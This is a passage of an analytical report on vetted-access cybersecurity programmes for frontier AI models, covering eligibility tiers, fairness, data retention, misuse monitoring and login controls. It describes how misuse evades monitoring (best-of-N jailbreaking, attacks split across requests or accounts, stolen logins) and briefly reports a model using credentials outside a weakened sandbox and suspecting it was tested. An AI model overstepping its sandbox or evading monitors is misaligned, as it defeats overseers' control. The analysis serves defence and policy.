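2. **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
3. **The environment it operates in.** Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use, and the risk that access "could be compelled".
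4. **Who the work is for.** Anthropic is more cautious when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, because these may pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.
5. **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

An applicant can address some of these by providing better documents or asking for a lower tier. It can't change its country's laws, and compelled access is a danger even when the applicant is honest. A government that raided a partner's office wouldn't find a copy of the model, but it could order the partner's staff to use it to search a foreign telephone network for flaws, or to hand over flaws they had already found.

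Anthropic's caution about military and police customers applies to organisations that "primarily" serve them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Glasswing launch partners, sell cloud services to the US military, but these sales are a small part of their business. A ten-person firm with a single army contract might primarily serve the military, even though the cloud companies do far more military work in total.

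By early December, Anthropic had dropped this list from its page and added the detailed proofs. Applicants could now see exactly which documents to submit, but could learn less about why a company with perfect documents might still be rejected.

### OpenAI's criteria and the biology programmes

OpenAI planned from early on to select partners by rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment to "objective criteria and methods", including strong identity checks, so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify. An organisation fills in an intake form, and an outside service, Persona, then verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

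Those last checks leave much to judgement. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The final factor resembles the reasoning behind Glasswing's first invitations, since a company with millions of users can strengthen more of the ecosystem than a small one. Anthropic's lists of documents are more objective than OpenAI's factors, at least for Red Team Access.

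The two companies also give individuals different access. Both limit them to the lowest tier, Defense Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Blue at OpenAI, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards set for that tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but keeps the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

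OpenAI's figures suggest that Blue can make little difference to riskier work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of a set of security requests under ordinary safeguards and 2 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, complied with 95 per cent. The requests presumably leaned towards dangerous work, since OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. Some researchers have complained that Blue's limits disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA summarised in November.

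Biology has smaller programmes. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI admits select institutions that already have service agreements with it and considers their biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI may put so much weight on how an institution governs its work because a laboratory can't show that it owns a virus the way a security team can show that it owns the network it wants to attack.

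### Three invented applicants

A regional power company that supplies 400,000 homes, for example, might have six security staff who want to confirm suspected flaws in its control software and analyse any malware they find. The company probably wouldn't have been invited in June, because an attack on it couldn't affect nearly 100 million people. In December it can apply for Defense Access and hope for an answer in two days. That is the relevant tier because both tasks are defensive. Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access.

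If the company had its own red team, it could seek Red Team Access. It could use its sector's security obligations in place of an audit certificate, but would also have to show that it was listed in the sector's registry. Tests of high-risk safety systems would still run into blocks at that level. To get Specialized Access, the company would have to show that it had authority to test such systems and that the blocks prevented necessary work. If it relied on an outside testing firm, that firm would have to apply instead.

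Another option for the power company is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It offers defenders of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, models, on-site engineers and research on threats. A visiting engineer might help a team of six more than a higher tier would.

The next applicant is a two-year-old testing firm with four testers, two of whom hold certificates in offensive security. It has a client reference from the spring but no CVE credit or accreditation. It can still qualify for Red Team Access as a smaller firm, because it has been registered for more than a year and has the minimum of two certified testers. If one of those two left before the firm applied, it would probably get only Defense Access until it hired a certified replacement or earned a CVE credit.

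Approval wouldn't yet let the firm do its main job, testing other people's systems. It also needs the separate managed-service approval, which it can apply for only once it is in the programme. If it waits for its Red Team decision first, it faces at least three weeks under Anthropic's target times, and probably longer with the current backlog. OpenAI would be more restrictive, because it excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak use and directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme.

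The hardest case is a security contractor outside the United States that earns most of its income from its country's foreign ministry. The contractor wants to attack the ministry's networks to see whether a spy could get in. This work probably falls under Specialized Access, because government administrative networks are among the high-risk systems. The US government would then help review a company that protects another country's diplomatic communications. The contractor would also need approval for external use, since the networks belong to its client.

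Under the October grounds, the decision would also depend on whom the ministry was buying for and whether local law allowed the government to order the contractor to use the model on its behalf. A foreign ministry is a civilian customer, so the caution about military, intelligence and police work doesn't apply automatically, but it would apply if the ministry were buying for an intelligence service. If local law allowed such orders, Anthropic seems most likely to refuse. If not, the contractor might get Defense Access for its own systems while the rest of the application waited. Anthropic has published no test for either fact, so the contractor couldn't work out the answer beforehand.

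The ministry's own security team could apply instead. That would remove the question of external use and the doubt about the final customer, but the risk of compelled access would remain because the applicant would be part of the government.

### The dispute over fairness

All eleven outside launch partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. The Tech Portal reports that Glasswing had no Indian members at first and that Nasscom, India's technology trade association, wrote to Anthropic to ask for inclusion. Nasscom argued that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. This is a strong argument because it relies on Anthropic's own criterion. If partners should be the organisations whose code most people depend on, a company that maintains banking software for clients on four continents has a good claim, wherever its offices are.

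The June expansion did include Indian organisations, though Anthropic didn't name them. It isn't clear whether the letter made any difference.

Anthropic's best defence of the first cohort is that American companies make much of the software the rest of the world runs. A hospital in Chennai that uses Windows gets Microsoft's fixes at the same time as one in Chicago. A small first group also made misuse less likely and easier to notice. These are good reasons to start with the largest vendors, but they don't explain why a list of over 50 partners included no large Indian software company.

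Outsiders can learn little from public announcements about who has joined, as the British case shows. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, as expecting to give British financial institutions access within a week. But the first British company to confirm its membership was the telecoms operator BT, at a government summit on AI adoption on 8 June (BT, 2026). Banks may already have had access for weeks without saying so, or the plan may have been delayed.

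BT attributed its membership of Anthropic's cyber project to its role in Britain's critical infrastructure and its work as a managed security provider, according to IT Brief UK's *BT joins Anthropic cyber project to bolster defences* (2026). Access that helps BT protect its own network serves the public. If it also helps BT sell security services, competitors outside the programme have reason to complain, because BT would owe that advantage to being selected for the programme rather than to winning customers on merit.

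Admitted companies treat membership as a selling point. ArmorCode, a security vendor, said in a statement reported by SecurityBrief US that its access through the Cyber Verification Program gives customers "an accurate picture of real risk". Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, made a bolder claim, according to The Tech Portal. It announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2, and its chief executive wrote on X that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". The company said it planned to check the source code of its own products, which would count as internal use. It didn't disclose its tier, so a customer can't tell whether it passed a demanding review or the two-day identity check. These statements show that companies expect membership to help sales, but they aren't evidence that it does.

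The order in which Anthropic opened its product approvals supports the complaint. In August it was already working with selected security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, while others could only register their interest. In October it still wasn't reviewing applications for customer products, and by December it had opened applications for constrained ones. A security company that Anthropic hadn't selected in August therefore couldn't apply for at least six weeks, while a rival might already have been building. Anthropic had a safety reason to begin with a few companies, because it was still learning how to keep customers from steering the model, but those companies also got a commercial lead.

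The October merger also favoured existing members, who moved from Glasswing into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. A newcomer must show that it tests critical systems and that the Red Team tier blocks its work. Few of the launch partners would obviously meet those requirements, since most had joined to repair their own software. Anthropic could hardly have cut them off in the middle of that work, but it could have set them a deadline to apply like everyone else.

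OpenAI has used the dispute against Anthropic. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company didn't want to be the "sole determinants" of who gets access, or to reserve its tools for "the Fortune 50" and others that could afford them (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Her objection about affordability was weak, because Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits. Her objection to favouring large companies was stronger, though OpenAI soon chose much the same companies. The launch partners for GPT-5.5-Cyber included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also Glasswing launch partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

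OpenAI has also promised to reach smaller defenders. It planned to admit hospitals, school districts and water utilities, among other groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. It now takes requests for subsidised access from infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security in August and began offering projects free scans in October. Such help matters at least as much as the right to apply, because a water utility with no security staff has no one to use the access it is given.

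A developer could remove most of the commercial unfairness without admitting less trustworthy companies. It could publish its criteria before inviting anyone, open each kind of product approval to all vetted companies on the same day, and make early members reapply after a fixed period. The national imbalance is harder to correct, because it comes partly from the risk that a government will force a company to hand over access. A developer that takes that risk seriously will sometimes turn away a well-run company because of the government it operates under.

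## Setting the terms on data and disclosure

Once a developer has approved a partner, the two have to agree on what happens to the information the work produces. This information moves in three separate flows, which are often grouped together as "data sharing". Usage data, meaning the partner's prompts and the model's answers, goes to the developer, which may keep it. Findings, meaning the flaws and repairs that come out of the work, may go to the developer and to other partners. They may also go to outsiders, such as the maker of the faulty software, a regulator or a newspaper.

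Terms covering one flow of information often don't affect the others. In May 2026, Anthropic let Glasswing partners speak more freely about their findings, but this did not change what it could see of their prompts. A partner may also have promised not to disclose its findings even if Anthropic never stores its prompts. EU officials are worried about what usage data Anthropic could see, so permission to publish findings would not settle their concerns.

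### Why developers want to keep prompts

A safety classifier can check each request as it arrives, but some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also show up only when a developer looks at many requests together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

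Stolen logins are a particular danger in a limited-partner programme, because a thief who takes over a partner's account bypasses the vetting. Suppose a bank's account is normally used for requests about payment software during London office hours, but then requests about power-station controllers start arriving at three in the morning. Each request might be acceptable from a partner with that level of access. The developer can detect the change only by comparing the requests with the account's past use, which it can't do if it has deleted the record.

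Developers also want people to check the automated flags. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that partners run 10,000 sessions in a month, one of which is malicious, and the automated check catches 90 per cent of malicious sessions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 100 innocent sessions and probably the malicious one, so roughly one flag in 110 is real. If the partners are penetration testers, whose ordinary work looks like an attack, the check might wrongly flag 20 per cent of sessions, which is 2,000 false alarms. A developer that cut off every flagged account would soon lose most of its partners, so somebody has to read what the model was asked to do.

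Anthropic's safety roadmap records that an internal report on improving its safeguards through new retention rules went to the company's leadership on 29 March, nine days before Glasswing launched (Anthropic, 2026). By 5 May, the company was working on a major project to change retention for certain future models. It also aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks. Such a system could reduce the number of prompts that employees read, but it would still need access to them.

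### What retained prompts expose

Partners send the model much of what an attacker would want. To find flaws in a program, the model usually has to read its source code. To judge how serious a flaw is, it may need to know which servers the program talks to and what protects them. The model's answer then describes a weakness that nobody has repaired, perhaps with a working exploit. A store holding a month of such conversations from many partners would be a valuable target, since a thief could skip the work of finding the flaws.

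Regulated companies had further objections, according to Anthropic. A company that lets another supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports, so many companies wanted their own staff, already trained and cleared for the material, to do any human review. Even perfect security at Anthropic would not resolve this objection, because the company may be breaking a rule as soon as an Anthropic employee reads the file.

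### Anthropic's default and its exceptions

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and their successors on every platform that offers them. The change affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes the company's prediction that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

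Anthropic stores conversations for at least 30 days. *Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic says it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

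In September Anthropic began offering some customers a temporary exemption that lets them use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The exemption affects only data storage and review. Classifiers still check every request as it arrives, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

The Cyber Verification Program builds on these rules. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone enrolled, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Former Glasswing members kept their existing terms for the models they were already using.

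A security company that sells a product built on the programme's models has to leave data retention on. If a hospital outside the programme buys the product, Anthropic may store the hospital's code under its agreement with the seller, so the hospital should ask the seller about retention before the first scan.

Partners that reach the models through a cloud company face different rules depending on which one they use. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, retained data ordinarily stays in Google's environment. A programme member must therefore accept an extra safety agreement for each project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic by setting `dataSharingEnabledProvider` to `ANTHROPIC`. This has to be done separately for each model and location, so a bank that uses two models in two regions must do it four times. Once sharing is on, retained data no longer stays only in Google's environment,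 which matters to organisations that chose Google for that reason.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption, which lets them avoid such review. Oddly, this excludes customers without an exemption even if they're willing to let Anthropic review their flagged prompts. They can still apply through another route, such as the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic itself handles the retained data.

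### Storage that the customer controls

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November. More than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, helped to design it. Customers must still retain data for 30 days for Mythos and Fable, but they keep it in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. "Zero data retention" here means only that Anthropic keeps no copy.

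Monitoring works in four steps:

1. Anthropic's systems, or those of the cloud company, transfer the prompts and answers to the customer's storage and promptly delete their temporary copies.
2. Automated software scans the stored conversations for patterns across requests. According to Metz, these are occasional scans of 15 minutes. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards within its own environment.
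3. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" with details such as the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes. Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff can't read the stored safety records directly either. Anthropic's software writes these records in a protected format, and they may include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers. A security team presumably has to match the identifiers in a Safety Case against the organisation's own logs. A company with poor logs could therefore receive a serious alert and be unable to tell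 what happened.

Exame also reports that the protection has a gap on Anthropic's own platform. It applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard way for a customer's software to send prompts, but doesn't automatically extend to separately uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. A bank that uploads its source code as a file would need to check which terms apply to that copy.

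FIS, which runs software for banks and payment networks, had tested models on its own systems through Glasswing. It welcomed the new arrangement because the retained data would stay in its own account and alerts would go straight to its security team. But under Anthropic's rules in early December, participants in the Cyber Verification Program still had to wait until the system was generally available to store retained data in their own accounts. Bedrock customers without an exemption were also waiting for the system.

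### OpenAI's terms for its Cyber models

OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain prompts and answers, though customers can apply to have that content left out. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, so a partner that wants both needs two approvals.

OpenAI used data terms to distinguish itself from Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 19 August that a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses safely without keeping their data. The technique, Private Safety Processing, resembles the system Anthropic announced two weeks later. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls.

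OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its employees don't get the flagged content. A customer that wants to appeal or help with an investigation can choose to share the relevant conversations. A security team that has lost access in the middle of an incident may feel it has little choice, so a partner should decide beforehand what it would be willing to share.

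OpenAI requires this monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber, so a project that uses the model with zero data retention must have Private Safety Processing set up. OpenAI is stricter here than Anthropic, whose exempt customers can use Mythos with zero data retention before any monitoring across requests is in place. The difference should shrink as those customers move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a model from particular customers after written notice, and store their content in encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also let people review content that its classifiers have flagged. A partner that has promised its clients that no supplier will ever read their data can't safely rely on either company's current terms to keep that promise.

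Both companies now offer much the same terms. They store data for 30 days by default, and customers that can't accept this can hold the data themselves, with automated scans. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from the company even while its computers process them.

### Confidentiality clauses and the May 2026 revision

The early dispute over Glasswing's secrecy concerned findings. In a Reuters report that CNA carried on 18 May, Anthropic said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). But the agreements under which companies received the model did contain confidentiality protections. Anthropic said the partners had asked for these because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried about being targeted by attackers.

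Both reasons are credible. A company that reports a flaw in its own product to Anthropic would want assurance that competitors won't hear about it. Thieves could also use a public list of partners to learn whose accounts can use Mythos. Anthropic didn't say whether the clauses bound the partners, the company itself or both. The clauses must have restricted partners to some extent, since partners would otherwise have had little need for permission to speak.

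Such restrictions are harmful when many organisations use the same software. Suppose one partner finds a flaw in a free software library that 30 other partners have built into their products. If the partner can't tell them, each must find the flaw itself or wait for the library's maintainers to publish a fix. If the warning has to go through Anthropic, the others must wait for Anthropic's staff to deal with it. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* pointed out that keeping Anthropic at the centre risked a bottleneck, especially if partners kept finding flaws at a high rate.

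In the week before the Reuters report, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership. They could also, at their own discretion, share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which usually means giving the software's maintainers a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it.

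The revision came roughly five weeks after the launch, or nearly a fifth of a six-month head start. The actual loss was probably smaller, because partners that were free to talk wouldn't have shared everything. Some may still share very little, since the revised terms permit disclosure but don't require it. A partner that finds a flaw in a component its competitors also use can fix its own copy without telling them. A developer could address this by requiring partners to report flaws in shared software to the software's maintainers within a fixed time, while exempting flaws in partners' own private systems.

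Anthropic separately promised on the programme's web page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, that it "will share what we learn so the whole industry can benefit". Retained prompts are a poor source for such lessons, because under the rules in force since June employees can't normally read them. With zero data retention or customer-held storage, Anthropic has none to read. It therefore has to learn mainly from its own research and from what partners choose to tell it. Confidentiality makes partners more willing to report, but also limits what Anthropic can pass on. Anthropic can protect partners and still share lessons by publishing totals and general methods, and by identifying a partner or its flaw only with that partner's consent.

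### A bank finds a flaw in its payment system

Suppose a bank with Defense Access uses Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own service. On day 1 the model searches the bank's payment system and finds a flaw in a component from an outside supplier. An attacker could use it to change the amount of a payment after a customer has approved it. The prompts contain source code and the names of internal servers, and the model's answer shows how the flaw works. The bank tells the supplier privately on day 3, and the supplier publishes a repair on day 60. The holders of the data would be as follows, if customer-held storage were already open to programme members:

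| | Default retention | Zero data retention | Customer-held storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The bank and Anthropic both hold the code, server names and flaw | Only the bank holds them once the model has answered | The bank holds them, with an encrypted copy in its own cloud account; Anthropic has at most an alert |
| Day 30 | The supplier also knows of the flaw; Anthropic is about to delete its copy, unless an exception applies | The bank and supplier know of the flaw; Anthropic has no copy | The bank and supplier know of the flaw; the required storage period is about to end |
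| After disclosure on day 60 | The public knows of the flaw; Anthropic holds the past 30 days' prompts and any older ones under an exception | The public knows of the flaw; only the bank holds the prompts | The public knows of the flaw; the bank holds the past 30 days' encrypted records |

Under default retention, Anthropic holds its first copy during the month when the flaw is most dangerous, because no repair is available. Each new request starts its own 30-day period. If the bank has Mythos test the supplier's repair on day 55, Anthropic keeps that conversation until about day 85. If a bank scans its systems every day, Anthropic always holds the bank's latest month of work.

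The exception for flagged content increases the bank's risk, because an automated check is more likely to flag a demonstration that the flaw works than a routine question about the code. The conversation Anthropic is most likely to keep after day 30 is therefore the one that would be most useful to a thief. This danger falls as the supplier's customers install the published repair, but the server names stay sensitive for as long as the bank uses those servers.

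Whichever storage option the bank chooses, the terms Anthropic gave Glasswing partners in May would let it warn its regulator and other banks on day 3, as well as the supplier. An early warning would let the other banks watch for suspicious payments or switch the component off, but more people could then leak the flaw before it was fixed. A sensible compromise is to tell the other banks which component to watch without explaining how the attack works.

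### The misuse each arrangement would miss

Default retention gives Anthropic the best view of how a partner uses the model, but a patient attacker can still avoid notice. If someone with access to the bank's account carries out one step of an attack every five weeks, and no step triggers a flag, Anthropic will have deleted the record of each step before the next arrives. Retention also won't expose misuse that looks like the partner's normal work. A dishonest bank employee could ask for the same scan described above, then sell the result. The prompts would look the same as an honest colleague's, and Anthropic wouldn't see the sale.

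Zero data retention misses those cases and many more. Classifiers would still stop a request that is plainly malicious by itself, but a thief using the bank's login could divide an attack into small tasks, and no later check would connect them. This makes the exemption in the Cyber Verification Program risky. It applies to all the programme's models, and Anthropic states no exception for the higher tiers, so an organisation could combine the loosest safeguards with the weakest monitoring. Until the exempt organisations move to customer-held storage, their own security teams have to spot stolen accounts.

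Customer-held storage makes it possible again to examine requests together, so it should catch a thief who splits an attack across several requests in one bank's account. It is weaker against an attacker who uses accounts at several banks. Each bank would store only part of the pattern, and if no part triggered an alert, Anthropic would have nothing to compare. Under default retention, Anthropic could in principle compare conversations from different banks.

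The arrangement also depends on the partner's honesty, because its own staff decide whether a flag is a false alarm. That works well when the culprit is an outsider or a junior employee, since the bank has good reason to catch them. It fails if the organisation is a front for criminals, or if the person misusing the model also reviews the alerts. Anthropic would know about the alert and could suspend the account, but it would have to ask to see the conversation to check the partner's explanation.

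Customer-held storage is the best of the three for a large bank that has passed a thorough review. It leaves no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal, and it catches much of what zero data retention would miss. It suits a freelance researcher less well, because Anthropic may know little about the applicant beyond a passport and a description of their work, and the alert would go to the person who caused it. For partners like that, the developer has good reason to keep the prompts itself.

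## Securing access and limiting use

A developer vets a partner once, but afterwards anyone with the partner's login can use the model, such as a thief, a dishonest employee or a customer who bought access from the partner. An approved user can also misuse the model with the partner's knowledge. The published rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program address all four dangers, though some much better than others.

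### Stolen logins

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, often a six-digit code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password. But a fake login page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key or a passkey stored on a device, prevent this because they respond only to the real site's address.

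Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, the two upper tiers. For Defense Access, any form of multi-factor authentication is enough until 15 December 2026, when phishing-resistant login becomes mandatory for that tier too.

Software usually logs in with an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account without a password or a second factor, and programmers often leave keys in source code or log files by accident. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days. If theft is equally likely on any day of a key's life, a stolen seven-day key works for another three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key that the partner replaces once a year. Three and a half days is still about four times the 20 hours a human would need to complete AISI's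 simulated takeover of a company network.

From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys in the Claude Console, the website where organisations manage their use of the models. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system the partner already trusts, such as its cloud provider, and receives a temporary credential. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controls the machine running the program can still request credentials from it.

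The December change matters because Defense Access has had the weakest login rules since the October merger, even though it can take the most users. The change may be hardest on the smallest members. A large bank probably has an identity system it can connect, but a freelance researcher who runs scripts with an API key may have to set one up.

Anthropic's instructions on API keys are inconsistent for the upper tiers. Applicants attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the Console requires them to turn keys off. The attestation may be meant for partners that access the models in other ways. A partner that built its tools around weekly keys and then used the Console would not have working access.

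### Devices and staff

Partners in the upper tiers must also use accounts on their company's own email domain and devices that the company controls. Company accounts make it easier to shut out an employee who leaves. Controlled devices help guard against malware, which can take over a session after the user has logged in, when even a security key doesn't help. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices. It also requires single sign-on, which puts many services behind one company login, so the company can cut off a person's access to all of them by closing one account.

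The upper tiers also require background checks, which are aimed at dishonest employees. These can uncover a conviction or a false CV, but they can't predict that an honest employee will later take a bribe. Outbound network controls limit what such a person can do by restricting which outside addresses a computer can contact. A tester then can't easily upload a new exploit to a private account or use the partner's machines to attack a stranger's network, though they can still photograph the screen. The controls also limit the damage if the model itself acts outside its assigned task. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, though Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was in a test.

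The people who run a cloud company's servers are insiders too. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Other partners have to rely on their cloud company's checks on its own staff.

Limiting each organisation to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access reduces the risk of both stolen logins and dishonest employees, because every extra user adds to both. In April, David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people across Glasswing's partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). With a limit of 25 users each, the roughly 50 organisations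 in the first cohort would have had about 1,250 at most. But the total still grows as organisations join. If 200 organisations filled their 25 seats, 5,000 people would have the least restricted access.

In the upper tiers, a partner may fill spare seats only with people on the team named in its application. Defense Access is much looser, especially on Anthropic's Team plan, where it covers every user and the company can't exclude anyone. A 60-person company that joined for its two security specialists would give the same access to its accountants. It could avoid this by applying from an Enterprise or Console account, where an administrator chooses who gets access.

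### What the partner attests and what the system enforces

Most of these controls depend on the applicant's word. Help Net Security reported in October that applicants had to provide proof of their security controls, but Anthropic's instructions ask only that an organisation "can attest" to having them. The Console enforces the rules on keys and the number of users:

| Control | Tiers | Main threat | How Anthropic applies it |
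|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Upper two now, Defense from 15 December | Stolen login | Applicant attests |
| Expiry or removal of API keys | All | Stolen key | Applicant attests; the Console also enforces it |
| Company-domain accounts | Upper two | Former employees, private accounts | Applicant attests |
| Organisation-controlled devices | Upper two | Stolen login | Applicant attests |
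| Outbound network controls | Upper two | Dishonest employee | Applicant attests |
| Background checks | Upper two | Dishonest employee | Applicant attests |
| Single sign-on, malware protection | Specialized | Stolen login, former employees | Applicant attests |
| Limit of 75 or 25 users | Upper two | Stolen login, dishonest employee | The Console counts users and cuts off access |

An attestation gives the developer a clear reason to remove a partner that lied, but the developer will often discover the lie only after something has gone wrong. This weakness is greatest with small testing firms. A company with its own red team may have to show an audit certificate, and the auditor will have looked at some of the controls the company attests to. A testing firm may qualify with one CVE credit, which doesn't show that it checked its employees' backgrounds. An outside audit would fix this, but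 a four-person firm might not be able to afford one. The developer could instead ask for evidence of one or two controls, picked at random, which would be cheaper.

### A company that runs out of seats

Anthropic advises organisations with more than one tier to treat each as privileged access and keep it in its own workspace, a separate area of the Console with its own members. An administrator has to assign a tier to a workspace before anyone can use that tier. The administrator can't assign it to the default workspace, where people might get access without anyone deciding to grant it.

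Suppose a telecoms company has approval for all three tiers. It puts 130 security staff and developers in a Defense workspace and 68 penetration testers in a Red Team workspace. Another 14 people, who test the equipment that routes emergency calls, go into a Specialized workspace because the Red Team safeguards block their work. The company also has seven IT administrators, who do no security testing.

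Every administrator of the organisation counts as a user in the upper tiers. Before the winter holidays, the head of IT makes two more people administrators to cover for absent colleagues:

| Tier | Team members | Seats used with 7 administrators | Seats used with 9 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Access | 68 | 75 | 77 | 75 |
| Specialized Access | 14 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

The company is now two seats over its Red Team limit. Under Anthropic's rules, every workspace loses access to the programme until the organisation is back within the limit. Read literally, this rule also cuts off the Specialized workspace, which has two seats to spare, and the Defense workspace, which has no limit. The head of IT may not know that the programme exists, and the 130 defenders see only that the model has started blocking their work.

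The quickest fix is to remove the two new administrators, though taking two testers out of the Red Team workspace would also work. Administrators take up Specialized seats, and 25 of them would leave none for anyone else. The company could later set up a separate Anthropic organisation for its security staff, with only two or three administrators. Approval doesn't carry over between organisations, so it would have to apply again and wait at least two weeks for Red Team Access.

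Counting administrators makes sense because they can add people to a workspace, so a thief who took over an administrator's account could let in anyone. Cutting off every workspace is harder to justify. A staffing change in one department could make a company under attack lose the model that another department was using to analyse the attacker's malware. Anthropic could enforce the same limit by rejecting the 76th user. Until it does, a partner should keep a few seats empty and tell whoever appoints administrators about the limit.

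### Misuse by approved users

In every tier, Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule misses users who don't state their intent.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the smaller programme in place before October, explains the reasons for such a list. Some work, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, is almost always malicious, so it stayed blocked whatever credentials the user had. Approval lifted only the blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability.

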